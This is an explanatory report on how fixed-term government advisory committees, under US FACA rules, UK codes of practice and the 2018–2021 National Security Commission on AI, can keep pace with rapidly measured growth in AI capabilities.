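# How fixed-term expert advisory committees keep pace with fast change in AI

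## Expert advisory committees and how to measure their speed

An expert advisory committee is a group of people from outside government who meet to give it advice, which it is free to ignore. The members are mostly scientists, engineers, doctors, lawyers or people from industry, and they usually have other jobs. These groups advise governments on subjects such as vaccines, food additives and nuclear safety, under names such as commission, council, board, panel and task force. The United States has about 1,000 of them at the federal level, according to *What is FACA?*, a guide from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees them under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA).

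Since 2018, several governments have set up expert advisory committees on artificial intelligence. Members typically serve for a limited term and often fix their programme of work a year or more ahead, while AI systems can gain important abilities within months. Part-time experts who plan this far ahead may not be able to turn to a new problem soon enough for their advice to matter, though some committee designs make a quick response much easier than others.

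### Who appoints the members and who sets the agenda

In the United States, Congress, the President and agency heads can all create advisory committees. They have mostly done so ad hoc, for one issue at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. In the UK, a minister or department normally creates them. A typical UK committee has at least one chair and several members with relevant expertise, skills or experience, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021).

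The UK and the United States differ on whom a committee member speaks for. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), a committee should not represent outside interests, even if some of its members come from them. American committees may include members who represent consumers or an industry, alongside experts and federal employees. This probably affects speed, because members who represent a group may have to consult it before they agree to a text.

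A committee's *charter* (the American term) or *terms of reference* (the British one) states what it may advise on, for whom and for how long. Under the good-practice indicators in the UK government's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to the Government*, the department and the committee agree a work programme in advance and settle at the same time whether the committee may start work "of its own volition". Advice from work that a committee starts itself is called *own-initiative advice*. The UK's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition, under its code of practice (SACN, 2023), sets its own agenda, answers requests from the UK's health departments and regularly looks for emerging issues, which officials call horizon scanning. Other committees only answer questions from a minister.

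Even a committee free to choose its own topics is limited by its terms of reference. The UK code makes committees responsible for raising future concerns, but only those within their terms. Suppose a panel's terms cover AI and jobs, and a new AI model can break into company networks. The panel would need new terms, or a generous reading of the old ones, before it could address the model.

The *secretariat* is the group of officials who arrange a committee's meetings, papers and agenda. The working protocol of the UK's Animals in Science Committee describes support that includes recruiting and preparing members, organizing workshops and public consultations, and keeping the committee within its remit. Members may meet only a few times a year, while the officials work every day, so developments between meetings reach the agenda largely through the officials. The secretariat also links the committee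 to the department it advises. The FSA Science Council, which advises the UK's Food Standards Agency, has no budget of its own. The agency supplies its secretariat, and an agency official must approve all spending, so the council can't commission a test at a week's notice unless the agency agrees.

A *fixed-term body* is a committee whose mandate, or whose members' appointments, end on a set date unless renewed. A *standing body* is a committee or office with no set end date. A committee can be both if it is permanent but its members rotate, say every three years, and the concern then is how much experience is lost when they leave. Where the whole mandate expires, members usually work toward a final report. A development a month before the deadline is either added at the last minute or left to a successor committee that may never exist.

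Governments can also rely on an office with its own salaried specialists, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff test AI models themselves and can start work without waiting for a quarterly meeting. But governments want committees in large part because their members, unlike these staff, are not officials.

### The four lags

A committee can be quick in one respect and slow in another, so a single figure for its speed would hide a good deal. Four intervals measure the speed of every committee in the cases below:

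- The *set-up lag* runs from the decision to create a body to its first meeting.
- The *notice lag* runs from a change in the world to the body's first recorded work on it.
- The *advice lag* runs from that first work to the delivery of advice.
- The *uptake lag* runs from the delivery of advice to a government decision that responds to it.

The notice, advice and uptake lags follow one another, so their sum is the whole delay from the change to the government's response. Adding the set-up lag would overstate that delay. If a government creates a committee because of a change, the notice lag already includes the set-up lag. If the committee already exists, the government set it up before the change.

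These measurements depend on records, so a committee whose members discuss something by phone for a month before it appears in any minutes will look slower than it was. The uptake lag cannot be calculated if the government never responds, and governments sometimes act before the advice arrives.

Even the date of a change can be a judgement call. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example from 2026. AISI had already reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, when it received a newer version. That version completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had finished before. No product launch marks the date of that change. Some evidence is also never published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests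 AI models, examined internal evidence at Anthropic, which then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A committee with less access than METR would presumably notice such a change later still.

### How long a change waits

Suppose a committee resets its agenda every T months and needs L months to produce advice once it starts. A change in the world happens at some moment between two resets. If every moment is equally likely, the wait for the next reset is spread evenly between 0 and T, with an average of T/2. Then the work itself takes L. So:

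- average delay = T/2 + L
- worst delay = T + L

With an annual programme (T = 12) and six months to write a report (L = 6), a change waits 12 months for advice on average (T/2 + L) and 18 months at worst (T + L). In each sum, the first term is the notice lag and the second is the advice lag. Any uptake lag is additional.

This is somewhat generous to the committee, because it assumes the members take up the change at the first reset after it happens. It also assumes the resets are evenly spaced. If the gaps between resets alternate between 6 and 18 months, the committee still resets once a year on average, but a random change is three times as likely to fall in a long gap as in a short one, so the average wait for a reset rises from 6 months to 7.5.

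Halving T from 12 months to 6 saves three months on average and six in the worst case. Halving L from 6 months to 3 saves three months in both cases. But a committee gains far more if it can act outside its regular agenda. Suppose the chair can call a special meeting within two weeks, and the committee can write a short form of advice in four. The total delay is then six weeks, whenever the change happens. It no longer depends on T, but on how quickly someone judges that the change deserves a special meeting. If the chair takes two months to decide that, the delay is about three and a half months.

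### How far AI moves during the wait

The best-known measure of AI progress over time is METR's *time horizon*. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first works out how long human experts take on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take human experts two hours, though the model may need only minutes to do them.

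METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update based on 228 tasks, estimates that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). The estimate depends a lot on the starting point. It is 196 days counting from 2019, which is about the seven months given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 89 days counting from 2024. AISI's newer figures, measured since late 2024 at 80% reliability, are 4.7 months for cyber tasks and 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months, falls between them. The table uses the three METR doubling times to calculate growth over the delays worked out above and over a three-year term.

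| Interval | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (special meeting, short advice) | 1.16 times | 1.25 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months (annual agenda, average) | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| 18 months (annual agenda, worst case) | 6.9 times | 18 times | 71 times |
| Three-year term | 48 times | 330 times | 5,000 times |

Recent growth is not far from the three-year figure in the middle column, though the three-year figures look implausibly large. METR puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A panel member who began a three-year term in March 2023 would have seen the horizon grow about 200-fold before leaving.

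Some of that growth reflects only a small gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's data and found that for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Counting only the growth above 30 minutes, horizons grew 24 times over those three years. The horizon of any one model is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table uses only the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation.

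Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because it concerns the growth rate too. Naam compared estimates on METR's scale with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than ordinary work and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work. For a committee on jobs, Naam's figures seem the better guide, and even the left-hand column may overstate the pace. A committee on cyberattacks has more reason to use METR's benchmark, since it needs to know when a model can first do something, even unreliably.

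The measure is also nearing the upper limit of its reliable range. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Why a jump is harder than steady growth

Committees can plan for steady growth, even when it is fast. Members who trust the 131-day figure can expect in January that the horizon will be about seven times as long a year later, and they can schedule a review of cyber risks for June. The topics can stay the same even as the numbers in the papers change. A sudden jump is harder to handle because the members chose their topics using a forecast that turned out wrong, and the programme may not include the topic they now need. They then have to drop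 or delay planned work (*reprioritization*), which is disruptive because the government picked the members for the old topics, the secretariat has commissioned papers, and a minister may be waiting for one of them.

AISI's estimates show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. It put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. A committee planning its year in November would have expected 2.8-fold growth, but three months later the newer estimate implied 5.9-fold growth. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Cotra, a professional AI forecaster, also guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By 5 March the leading model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast "much too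 conservative".

The pace of AI progress may also have increased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development), summarizes METR's conclusion at Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

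It can be hard to tell at the time whether an apparent jump in AI ability is real. AISI's set of cyber tasks had only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could not tell how much further the model's ability extended or whether a new trend had begun. Committee members who wait for confirmation add to the notice lag, but those who don't may abandon a good programme because of noise.

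The cases refer to the changes listed here. The horizons are METR's, at 50% success, except for Opus 4.6, which has Cotra's figure for METR's estimate. Release dates up to 2025 come from *The Autonomous Frontier*.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public.
- March 2023: GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes.
- September 2024: OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.
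- April 2025: OpenAI's o3, about 2 hours.
- August 2025: GPT-5, about 3.5 hours.
- 24 November 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, a little over 5 hours. By now the main news is *agents*, meaning AI models that use tools such as a web browser or a computer to pursue a goal over many steps.
- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours.
- Spring 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceed AISI's cyber trends.
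- June 2026: GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI puts it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyberattack tasks, where the gap for open-weight models in 2025 had been 6 to 10 months.
- November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 sets a record on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report.

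### Three answers

One view is that committees are inherently too slow and should give way to technical staff who monitor AI continuously. *Agile AI governance*, by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, comes close to this view, though it is about governance in general. It calls for oversight that adapts "continuously, not periodically", and recommends national AI observatories and centres that evaluate models. A more optimistic view is that most of the delay comes from the fixed agenda, and that better design can remove it. Defra's *SAC handbook* (2021) already lets the science advisory council of the UK's environment department set up temporary subgroups for emergencies. Others think that committees exist to make slow judgements and should not chase events. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defends a slow process of this sort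 for the United Nations, arguing that building consensus among governments has political value in itself. Its model is the UN's climate panel, whose reports take five to seven years. But it also calls for a separate, faster assessment every year, led by independent scientists.

Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what a government asks. Advice on who should pay when an AI system causes harm could easily still hold after a sevenfold rise in the horizon, but advice on whether current models can help an unskilled attacker could be wrong before the committee has finished writing it. Technical staff also face this problem to some extent, as AISI found when the models became too capable for its tests.

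## The rules that pace US federal advisory committees

Most US federal advisory committees work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, whose procedures limit how fast they can work. Congress passed it to address other problems. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) recounts that a House committee complained in 1970 that agencies were creating advisory groups without any overall policy. Congress also disliked how much of the advice reached officials out of public view. The Act's six opening findings are mostly about keeping committees few and the public informed, and none concerns how quickly a committee should work.

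### Creating a committee

The procedure depends on who decides to create the committee. A committee is *non-discretionary* if Congress or the President orders an agency to set it up, and *discretionary* if the agency chooses to do so itself. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58% of them and presidential directives 3%, and the remaining 400 or so were discretionary.

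For a discretionary committee, the current steps come from GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025), a rewrite of the rules that took effect in December 2025:

1. The agency head approves a written case that the committee is essential to the agency's business and that the advice isn't available elsewhere in the government. It has to cover the costs, the criteria for choosing members and the agency's other committees.
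2. The agency consults GSA's Committee Management Secretariat, which oversees all the committees, and the White House budget office gets a copy. The secretariat may add its own view of whether the committee is in the public interest.
3. The agency publishes the case in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, at least 7 calendar days before it files the charter.
4. The agency files the charter with Congress, GSA and a few other offices. Until then the committee may not meet or do anything else.

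The rules set a number of days only for the wait between publishing notice of a committee and filing its charter. That wait is 7 days, down from 15 in an older text of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the secretariat can agree to a shorter one in exceptional circumstances. Before publishing, the agency must also wait for the secretariat's assessment, or for word that none is coming, and the rules set no deadline for either. If Congress or the President has ordered the committee, the agency can skip the written case and the 7 days, and only has to file the charter.

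The committee then needs members. The Act calls for a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view, so the agency should work out whom the advice might affect and search widely for candidates. The balance requirement also makes it harder to change the committee's subject later, because twenty people who are balanced for advice on AI and jobs probably won't be balanced for advice on AI and cyberattacks.

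### Calling a meeting

Every committee has a *designated federal officer*, a government employee without whom it cannot meet. The officer calls or approves each meeting, attends it, and may adjourn it in the public interest. The officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the President. Most federal committees therefore need an official's permission to give advice on their own initiative. The officer could add a new AI model to the agenda in an afternoon or keep it off indefinitely.

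The agency then has to announce the meeting. The Act requires only "timely" notice, but GSA's rules set the minimum at 15 calendar days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an agency may give less notice in exceptional circumstances if it publishes its reasons. The later wording in *41 C.F.R. §§ 102-3.150* adds two examples, a national emergency and a natural disaster. The release of a powerful AI model is neither, but the agency decides what counts as exceptional, and a model that could break into power companies' networks could plausibly qualify.

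A meeting requires 15 days' notice even if it is closed to the public. An agency head can close all or part of a meeting for certain reasons, such as a discussion of classified material, but only the President can waive the notice, on grounds of national security. Anyone may attend an open meeting or file a statement, and the public can inspect the minutes, drafts and working papers. These rules also cover online gatherings to deliberate.

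### Shortcuts

The head of an agency can amend a discretionary committee's charter at any time to change what the committee works on, and can file and announce the new text on the same day. If terms could change only at the two-year renewal, a new topic would wait 12 months on average, so amendments could save a lot of time. They help less with non-discretionary committees, about six in ten of the total, because Congress or the President would first have to change the statute or presidential directive that sets their scope.

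Committees usually save time on the work itself by using subcommittees. The Act defines advisory committees to include subcommittees, but GSA's rules generally exempt a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee. A few members can therefore start drafting, with the federal officer present, during the 15-day notice period for the full meeting. The full committee then discusses the draft in public and adopts it.

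If a subcommittee of a discretionary committee includes anyone from outside the parent committee, the agency must consult the secretariat and write a full justification, as it would for a new committee. This is a drawback in fast-moving subjects like AI, where the person who best understands a model released last month may well be an outsider.

Officials can also avoid the Act altogether by asking for *individual* advice. The Act doesn't apply to roundtables, listening sessions or small groups of experts who don't meet regularly or make collective recommendations. An agency could invite ten AI researchers to meet the next day, hear each one's opinion, and publish nothing. It would learn a lot quickly, but nobody would have to reconcile the ten opinions, and the public might never hear of them.

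### From proposal to recommendation

If a topic already falls within a committee's charter, the process takes about three weeks at best, including a few days for publication at either end. The officer approves an agenda and sends off the notice at once, a subcommittee drafts the text during the 15-day notice period, and the full committee adopts it at its meeting.

A committee that meets only twice a year can take 12 months to act on a new topic. A topic that comes up just after a meeting waits six months for the next one, where the committee hands it to a subcommittee. The committee adopts the subcommittee's result at the following meeting, six months later. The FBI's advisory board on shared police databases meets twice a year, according to *AI in Criminal Justice*, a Stanford Law School comparison of advisory models (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026).

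A new committee faces fixed waits of 22 days (7 + 15) if the agency announces the first meeting on the day it files the charter. The agency probably can't recruit a balanced membership that quickly, so three months seems a more sensible low figure. The high figure is 16 months, which is how long the AI committee that Congress ordered in January 2021 took to hold its first meeting. Another six months to adopt a recommendation brings the total to 22 months.

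The figures in brackets show how much METR's time horizon would grow in the meantime if it doubled every 131 days. The middle row includes one week to two months for amending the charter. The durations are estimates, except for the fixed waits.

| Route to a published recommendation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existing committee, topic within its charter | 3 weeks (1.1 times) | 12 months (6.9 times) |
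| Existing discretionary committee, charter amended first | 4 weeks (1.2 times) | 14 months (9.5 times) |
| New committee | 3 months (1.6 times) | 22 months (35 times) |

The Act's fixed waits matter fairly little. They make up most of the three weeks in the top row, but only about 3% of the 22 months in the bottom row. Appointments, internal approvals and the meeting calendar account for nearly all the rest, and an agency could speed up all of those without a change in the law.

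The Act mostly does not govern what happens after a committee makes a recommendation. If a committee that advises the President makes a public report, the President has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about it, or why it will do nothing. The Act sets no such deadline for agencies, so it does not limit the uptake lag of committees that advise them.

### The record of the committees

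In the 2015 fiscal year, 1,009 committees with 72,200 members held 7,421 meetings and cost more than $367 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016). That is about seven meetings and $364,000 per committee. Policy committees probably fall short of this fairly good pace, because the average includes committees that help agencies award grants, which may meet far more often. The Food and Drug Administration has said that its own committees usually meet fewer than four times a year.

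Counts of recommendations have the same problem. Astrachan and colleagues cite GSA's figure of more than four million recommendations over the lifetimes of the committees that existed in 2025. That is around 4,000 per committee, so most are unlikely to be policy advice.

Agencies vary widely in how much they act on committee advice. Only 38% of committees reported in 2025 that they had contributed to major policy changes, but the FBI's board reported that the bureau had adopted 96% of its recommendations. The board has an unusual advantage because its advice feeds into the standards for using the FBI's databases, and a police force that ignores those standards can lose access. Most committees can only persuade, and an AI committee would be in the same position unless the government tied its advice to something like grants or procurement.

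The committees and agencies report all these adoption figures themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the cost data of 11 committees for 2017 and 2018 and found that about 29% of the entries in GSA's database didn't match the agencies' own records. Influence is harder to record than cost, so the adoption figures deserve some suspicion. GAO also thought agencies could do better at telling the public how they had responded to recommendations.

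The evidence on independence is more favourable. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998) reports that surveyed members generally thought their committees gave balanced and independent advice. GAO's later audit found that agencies protect this independence partly by limiting members' contact with officials outside meetings. This slows committees, because news between meetings reaches members mostly through those officials.

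Responsiveness is one of six criteria in the Stanford comparison, alongside ease of creation, expertise, transparency, stability and influence. Astrachan and colleagues define it as the capacity to detect, prioritize and address new developments in time. They apply it to federal advisory committees, congressional committees, agencies that work for Congress, and sentencing commissions (expert bodies that write guidelines for judges).

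They are a bit inconsistent about how fast advisory committees are. In one place they warn that committees that meet a few times a year may be too slow for AI, but in their synthesis they put the same committees among the faster models because an agency can convene one easily. A committee that is easy to create isn't necessarily fast. One official's decision may be enough to start a new committee, but it may then need a year or more to produce anything, whereas an existing committee can answer in weeks. They are also wrong that Congress must re-charter each committee every two years. The agency or the President renews a committee, and Congress only receives the charter.

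Their main recommendation holds up better. They want a quick mechanism for new capabilities alongside slower evaluation, with permanent technical staff to support the appointed members. The US Sentencing Commission has such staff and amends its guidelines every year.

### Cuts and renewals in 2025 and 2026

On 19 February 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy", that ended several named committees and told officials to find more to end. GSA closed its committee on open government within days. It also closed a committee that had just begun to work on AI.

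The Acquisition Policy Federal Advisory Committee had 20 or so members who advised the General Services Administration (GSA) on government purchasing. It started in 2022 with sustainability, and a second group took up the responsible use of AI around October 2024. The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order* reports that on 25 February 2025 the members received an email saying that the acting head of GSA had terminated the committee. The AI group had held only preliminary meetings. One member guessed that the committee's advice would have got in the way of plans to rewrite the purchasing rules.

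GSA called the committee discretionary when it renewed the charter, in a notice listed in Justia's *General Services Administration July 3, 2024* (2024). An agency head may end a discretionary committee early. The Fulcrum instead describes the committee as statutory, which would have made the termination legally doubtful. GSA closed it about eight months into its two-year term, six days after the President's order. Six days is about a quarter of the minimum wait for a replacement.

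Committees based on presidential directives came up for renewal in autumn 2025. A 2023 order by President Biden had continued 37 of them until 30 September 2025. President Trump's order *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, signed on 29 September, continues 22 until 30 September 2027. Of these, 19 were on Biden's list and three are new. Trump's order does not include the other 18 from Biden's list, though some of them may have ended before September.

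The 22 include the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an obvious source of advice on AI, but not the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which might have looked at AI-enabled attacks on power or water systems. Seven of the 22 advise on national monuments.

The December 2025 rules made renewal more work. An agency that wants to keep a discretionary committee now has to send GSA's secretariat an account of the committee's accomplishments, its costs and the reasons to continue it. The Administrator of GSA ratified the rules on 14 January 2026, and GSA (2026) published the ratification "out of an abundance of caution". An administration can also change a committee's members without changing its charter, as the health secretary did with a vaccine committee in June 2025.

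### What the two-year limit does

Congress meant the two-year limit to clear out committees that had outlived their purpose. The Act's findings include the complaint that nobody had properly reviewed the need for many committees. Without a deadline, most would probably carry on, because ending a committee offends its members and keeping it is little trouble for any one official. With the limit, somebody has to justify each committee every two years, which is also a natural time to rewrite an old agenda.

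The record only modestly supports this reading. Presidents have signed a batch renewal in September of every odd-numbered year since 1985, and the Committee for the Preservation of the White House, which dates from the 1960s, is still included. There were 1,009 federal advisory committees in 2015 and 1,021 in 2023.

Large cuts in the number of committees have come from presidential orders. In 1993 President Clinton told agencies to end a third of their discretionary committees, and the overall number fell by about a third in the following years. But average membership rose from about 21 to 38 between 1988 and 1997, and the average cost per committee roughly doubled, according to GAO. The auditors suspected that agencies had merged committees instead of dropping their work. President Trump ordered another cut of a third in 2019, and President Biden revoked that order in January 2021.

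The other reading is that expiry mainly gives the executive power over its advisers. The National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Justice Department, is a fairly clear example. The department had adopted many of its recommendations, including one against using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" in testimony. The new administration let the commission's charter expire in April 2017, three months after the change of President. Nothing in this record suggests that the commission's agenda was out of date.

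An administration can end a discretionary committee before it expires, as happened to the purchasing committee. Under GSA's rules, the agency head must first determine that the committee has fulfilled its purpose or no longer serves it. Letting a committee expire takes less effort, because it ends at the two-year mark if the agency head does nothing.

This works to some extent even on committees that Congress has made permanent. They still need a new charter every two years, and GSA treats a committee without one as inactive, so an agency could halt a committee by not filing its new charter.

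This power is defensible, because an elected government should be able to choose whom it listens to, and a new President may reasonably not want the last one's advisers. Astrachan and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Feinstein and Hemel, who argue that administrations use committees largely to counterbalance the views of career officials. If so, turnover is part of the purpose. But it is bad for tracking a technology, because members who expect their committee to lose its charter after an election have little reason to build the expertise that would help them notice the next sudden advance.

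On balance the evidence favours the lever, at least for committees on contested subjects. Permanence isn't a complete remedy either. Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 with no two-year limit, then closed it in 1995 by cutting off its funding. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, has suggested that when Congress creates a committee, it should either say how long the committee will last or give it a clear mission and end it when the mission is complete. The second option would suit a committee with one question to answer, but it is hard to see when a committee that watches for new AI capabilities would be finished.

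## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

Congress gave the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) one mandate, one main report to write and a closing date. Most federal committees can be renewed every two years, but the Commission was always going to end, so it shows unusually clearly how a fixed term affects advice about AI.

### Founding, members and money

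The Commission began with a section of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Congress passes such an act every year to set defence policy, and lawmakers attach a lot of other business to it because it nearly always becomes law. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) calls Representative Elise Stefanik the key lawmaker behind the section.

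The Commission's task was to advise the President and Congress on how to develop AI for national security and defence. Its *Final Report* lists the subjects it had to cover, which range from research funding and the workforce to ethics, the risks of military use and "the future evolution of AI". These terms were broad enough that the members never needed a new charter to take up a new kind of model.

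Senior members of six congressional committees, from both parties, chose 12 of the 15 commissioners. The defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Other commissioners held senior posts at Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In a signing statement, the White House welcomed the Commission but objected to Congress choosing 12 members of an executive branch body.

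The way commissioners were appointed probably helped the Commission's advice become law. The leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees, which write the defence bill, nominated four commissioners, including Schmidt and Work, according to NSCAI's list of members. The defence act for fiscal 2021 adopted many of the Commission's recommendations, and Congress named it after Mac Thornberry, the congressman who had nominated Schmidt.

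Congress also set aside $10 million of the Defense Department's money for the commission, according to *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. That is about $4.6 million a year over the 26 months to the original end date of October 2020, roughly 13 times what the average federal committee cost in 2015. The money paid for staff, and Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* thanks a full-time team as well as civilian and military personnel on loan from agencies. The commissioners all had other jobs and met as a full commission every other month and in working groups every month, so the staff presumably did most of the work in between.

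The commission took about seven months to set up, counting from the signing of its founding act to 11 March 2019, the date of the earliest meeting mentioned in the same court's 2020 ruling. The act had asked for a first report within 180 days. Counted from the signing, that period ended on 9 February, a month before the meeting. An internal slide (NSCAI, 2020) gave the due date as May 2019, but the report came in July. The next report was due in August and came in November. A short statutory deadline has little effect if nobody has yet appointed the members or hired the staff.

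### Advice in instalments

The commissioners issued their advice in pieces, having decided early not to save everything for the end. In the final report they compared a one-off assessment of the technology to catching "lightning in a bottle".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Initial report |
| November 2019 | First interim report |
| December 2019 | Congress extends the Commission by a year, to October 2021 |
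| By 6 May 2020 | Paper on privacy in COVID-19 contact tracing |
| 20 July 2020 | Vote on recommendations to Congress |
| October 2020 | Second interim report |
| January 2021 | Public draft of the final report |
| 1 March 2021 | Final report |
| October 2021 | Closure |

In 2020 the Commission also sent two quarterly memorandums, so Congress received something new about every three months. On average, a finding waits half the interval between deliveries, or about six weeks on this schedule. With a single report after 24 months of work, the average wait would have been 12 months.

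The contact-tracing paper is the best evidence that the Commission could change course. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and within eight weeks the Commission had published recommendations on contact-tracing apps, a topic nobody could have put on its agenda in 2019. The recommendations included limits on the data the apps collect and a requirement for users' consent.

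For legislation, the calendar of the defence bill mattered more than average waits. House and Senate negotiators issued the final text of the fiscal 2021 bill on 3 December 2020 (Foundation for Defense of Democracies [FDD], 2020). The Commission's final report was still three months away, so everything the act took from the Commission came from its earlier instalments. A recommendation approved on 20 July had an uptake lag of about four and a half months. If the commissioners had saved their advice for the final report, the fiscal 2022 act would have been the first defence act to include any of it. Congress passed that act in December 2021, two months after the Commission closed.

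The Commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the fiscal 2021 act, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). That act also made the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Outside counts are less precise. Lamberth (2021), of the think tank CNAS, found that "several" recommendations were in the 2022 act. NDIA (2021), a defence industry association, listed more legislation, but some of it was still in draft.

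One figure is much higher and almost certainly wrong. The newsletter article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) cites *Wired* for a count of over 190 laws in 2021 alone, but Congress passed fewer than 100 laws of any kind that year. The article also reports the former Commission spokesperson's figure of 19 recommendations, so the larger number may be a tenfold error. About 20 recommendations in the first act and several in the next seems a fair estimate.

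The commissioners made their recommendations easier to adopt by supplying draft legislative text and draft executive orders with their final report. A congressional aide could copy a clause straight into a bill. The number of clauses adopted is a poor measure of how much they mattered, though, partly because small changes are the easiest to copy.

### Open meetings by court order

For its first year the Commission worked almost entirely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for the Commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019. According to EPIC's complaint, the commissioners had by then held at least 13 meetings and heard more than 100 briefings without publishing an agenda or minutes.

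The case involved the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records that a government agency already holds, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which would have required the Commission to hold open meetings. The government first argued that the Commission was not an agency, so the records law didn't apply. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December 2019. The government then argued that the Commission could not be an advisory committee because it was an agency.

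McFadden rejected this too, on 1 June 2020, because "agency" has two legal meanings. In the records law, it includes any "establishment in the executive branch", which is what Congress had called the Commission. FACA uses a narrower meaning, limited to bodies with substantial independent authority, such as the power to make binding decisions. The Commission could only make recommendations. McFadden also noted that Congress, in the same 2018 act, had exempted a sister body on cybersecurity from both laws but not the Commission.

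As a fallback, the government argued that FACA did not apply because the commissioners were technically federal employees, and the act does not cover groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. But McFadden found that the commissioners were temporary because the Commission was temporary, and that they were intermittent rather than part-time workers because they had day jobs and met every other month.

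Openness does not seem to have slowed the Commission much. It held its first public meeting seven weeks after the ruling on meetings, and Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reports that the members approved a set of recommendations there. According to the final report, the Commission held five public sessions. That is at least one every eight weeks over the 32 weeks from the first public meeting to the final vote, about the rate at which it had met in private. The Commission delivered its first two reports late, while its meetings were closed, and its final report on time, after they opened. The extra year helped, but Congress had granted it about six months before the ruling.

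The burden of disclosure fell mainly on the staff. The Commission had no system for handling records requests when EPIC sued, and the court ordered it to process 800 pages a month. By March 2021 the Commission had released more than 2,500 pages and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. The comments didn't always change the outcome. EPIC complained that the final report proposed no binding limits on the use of AI, although EPIC had urged them in writing.

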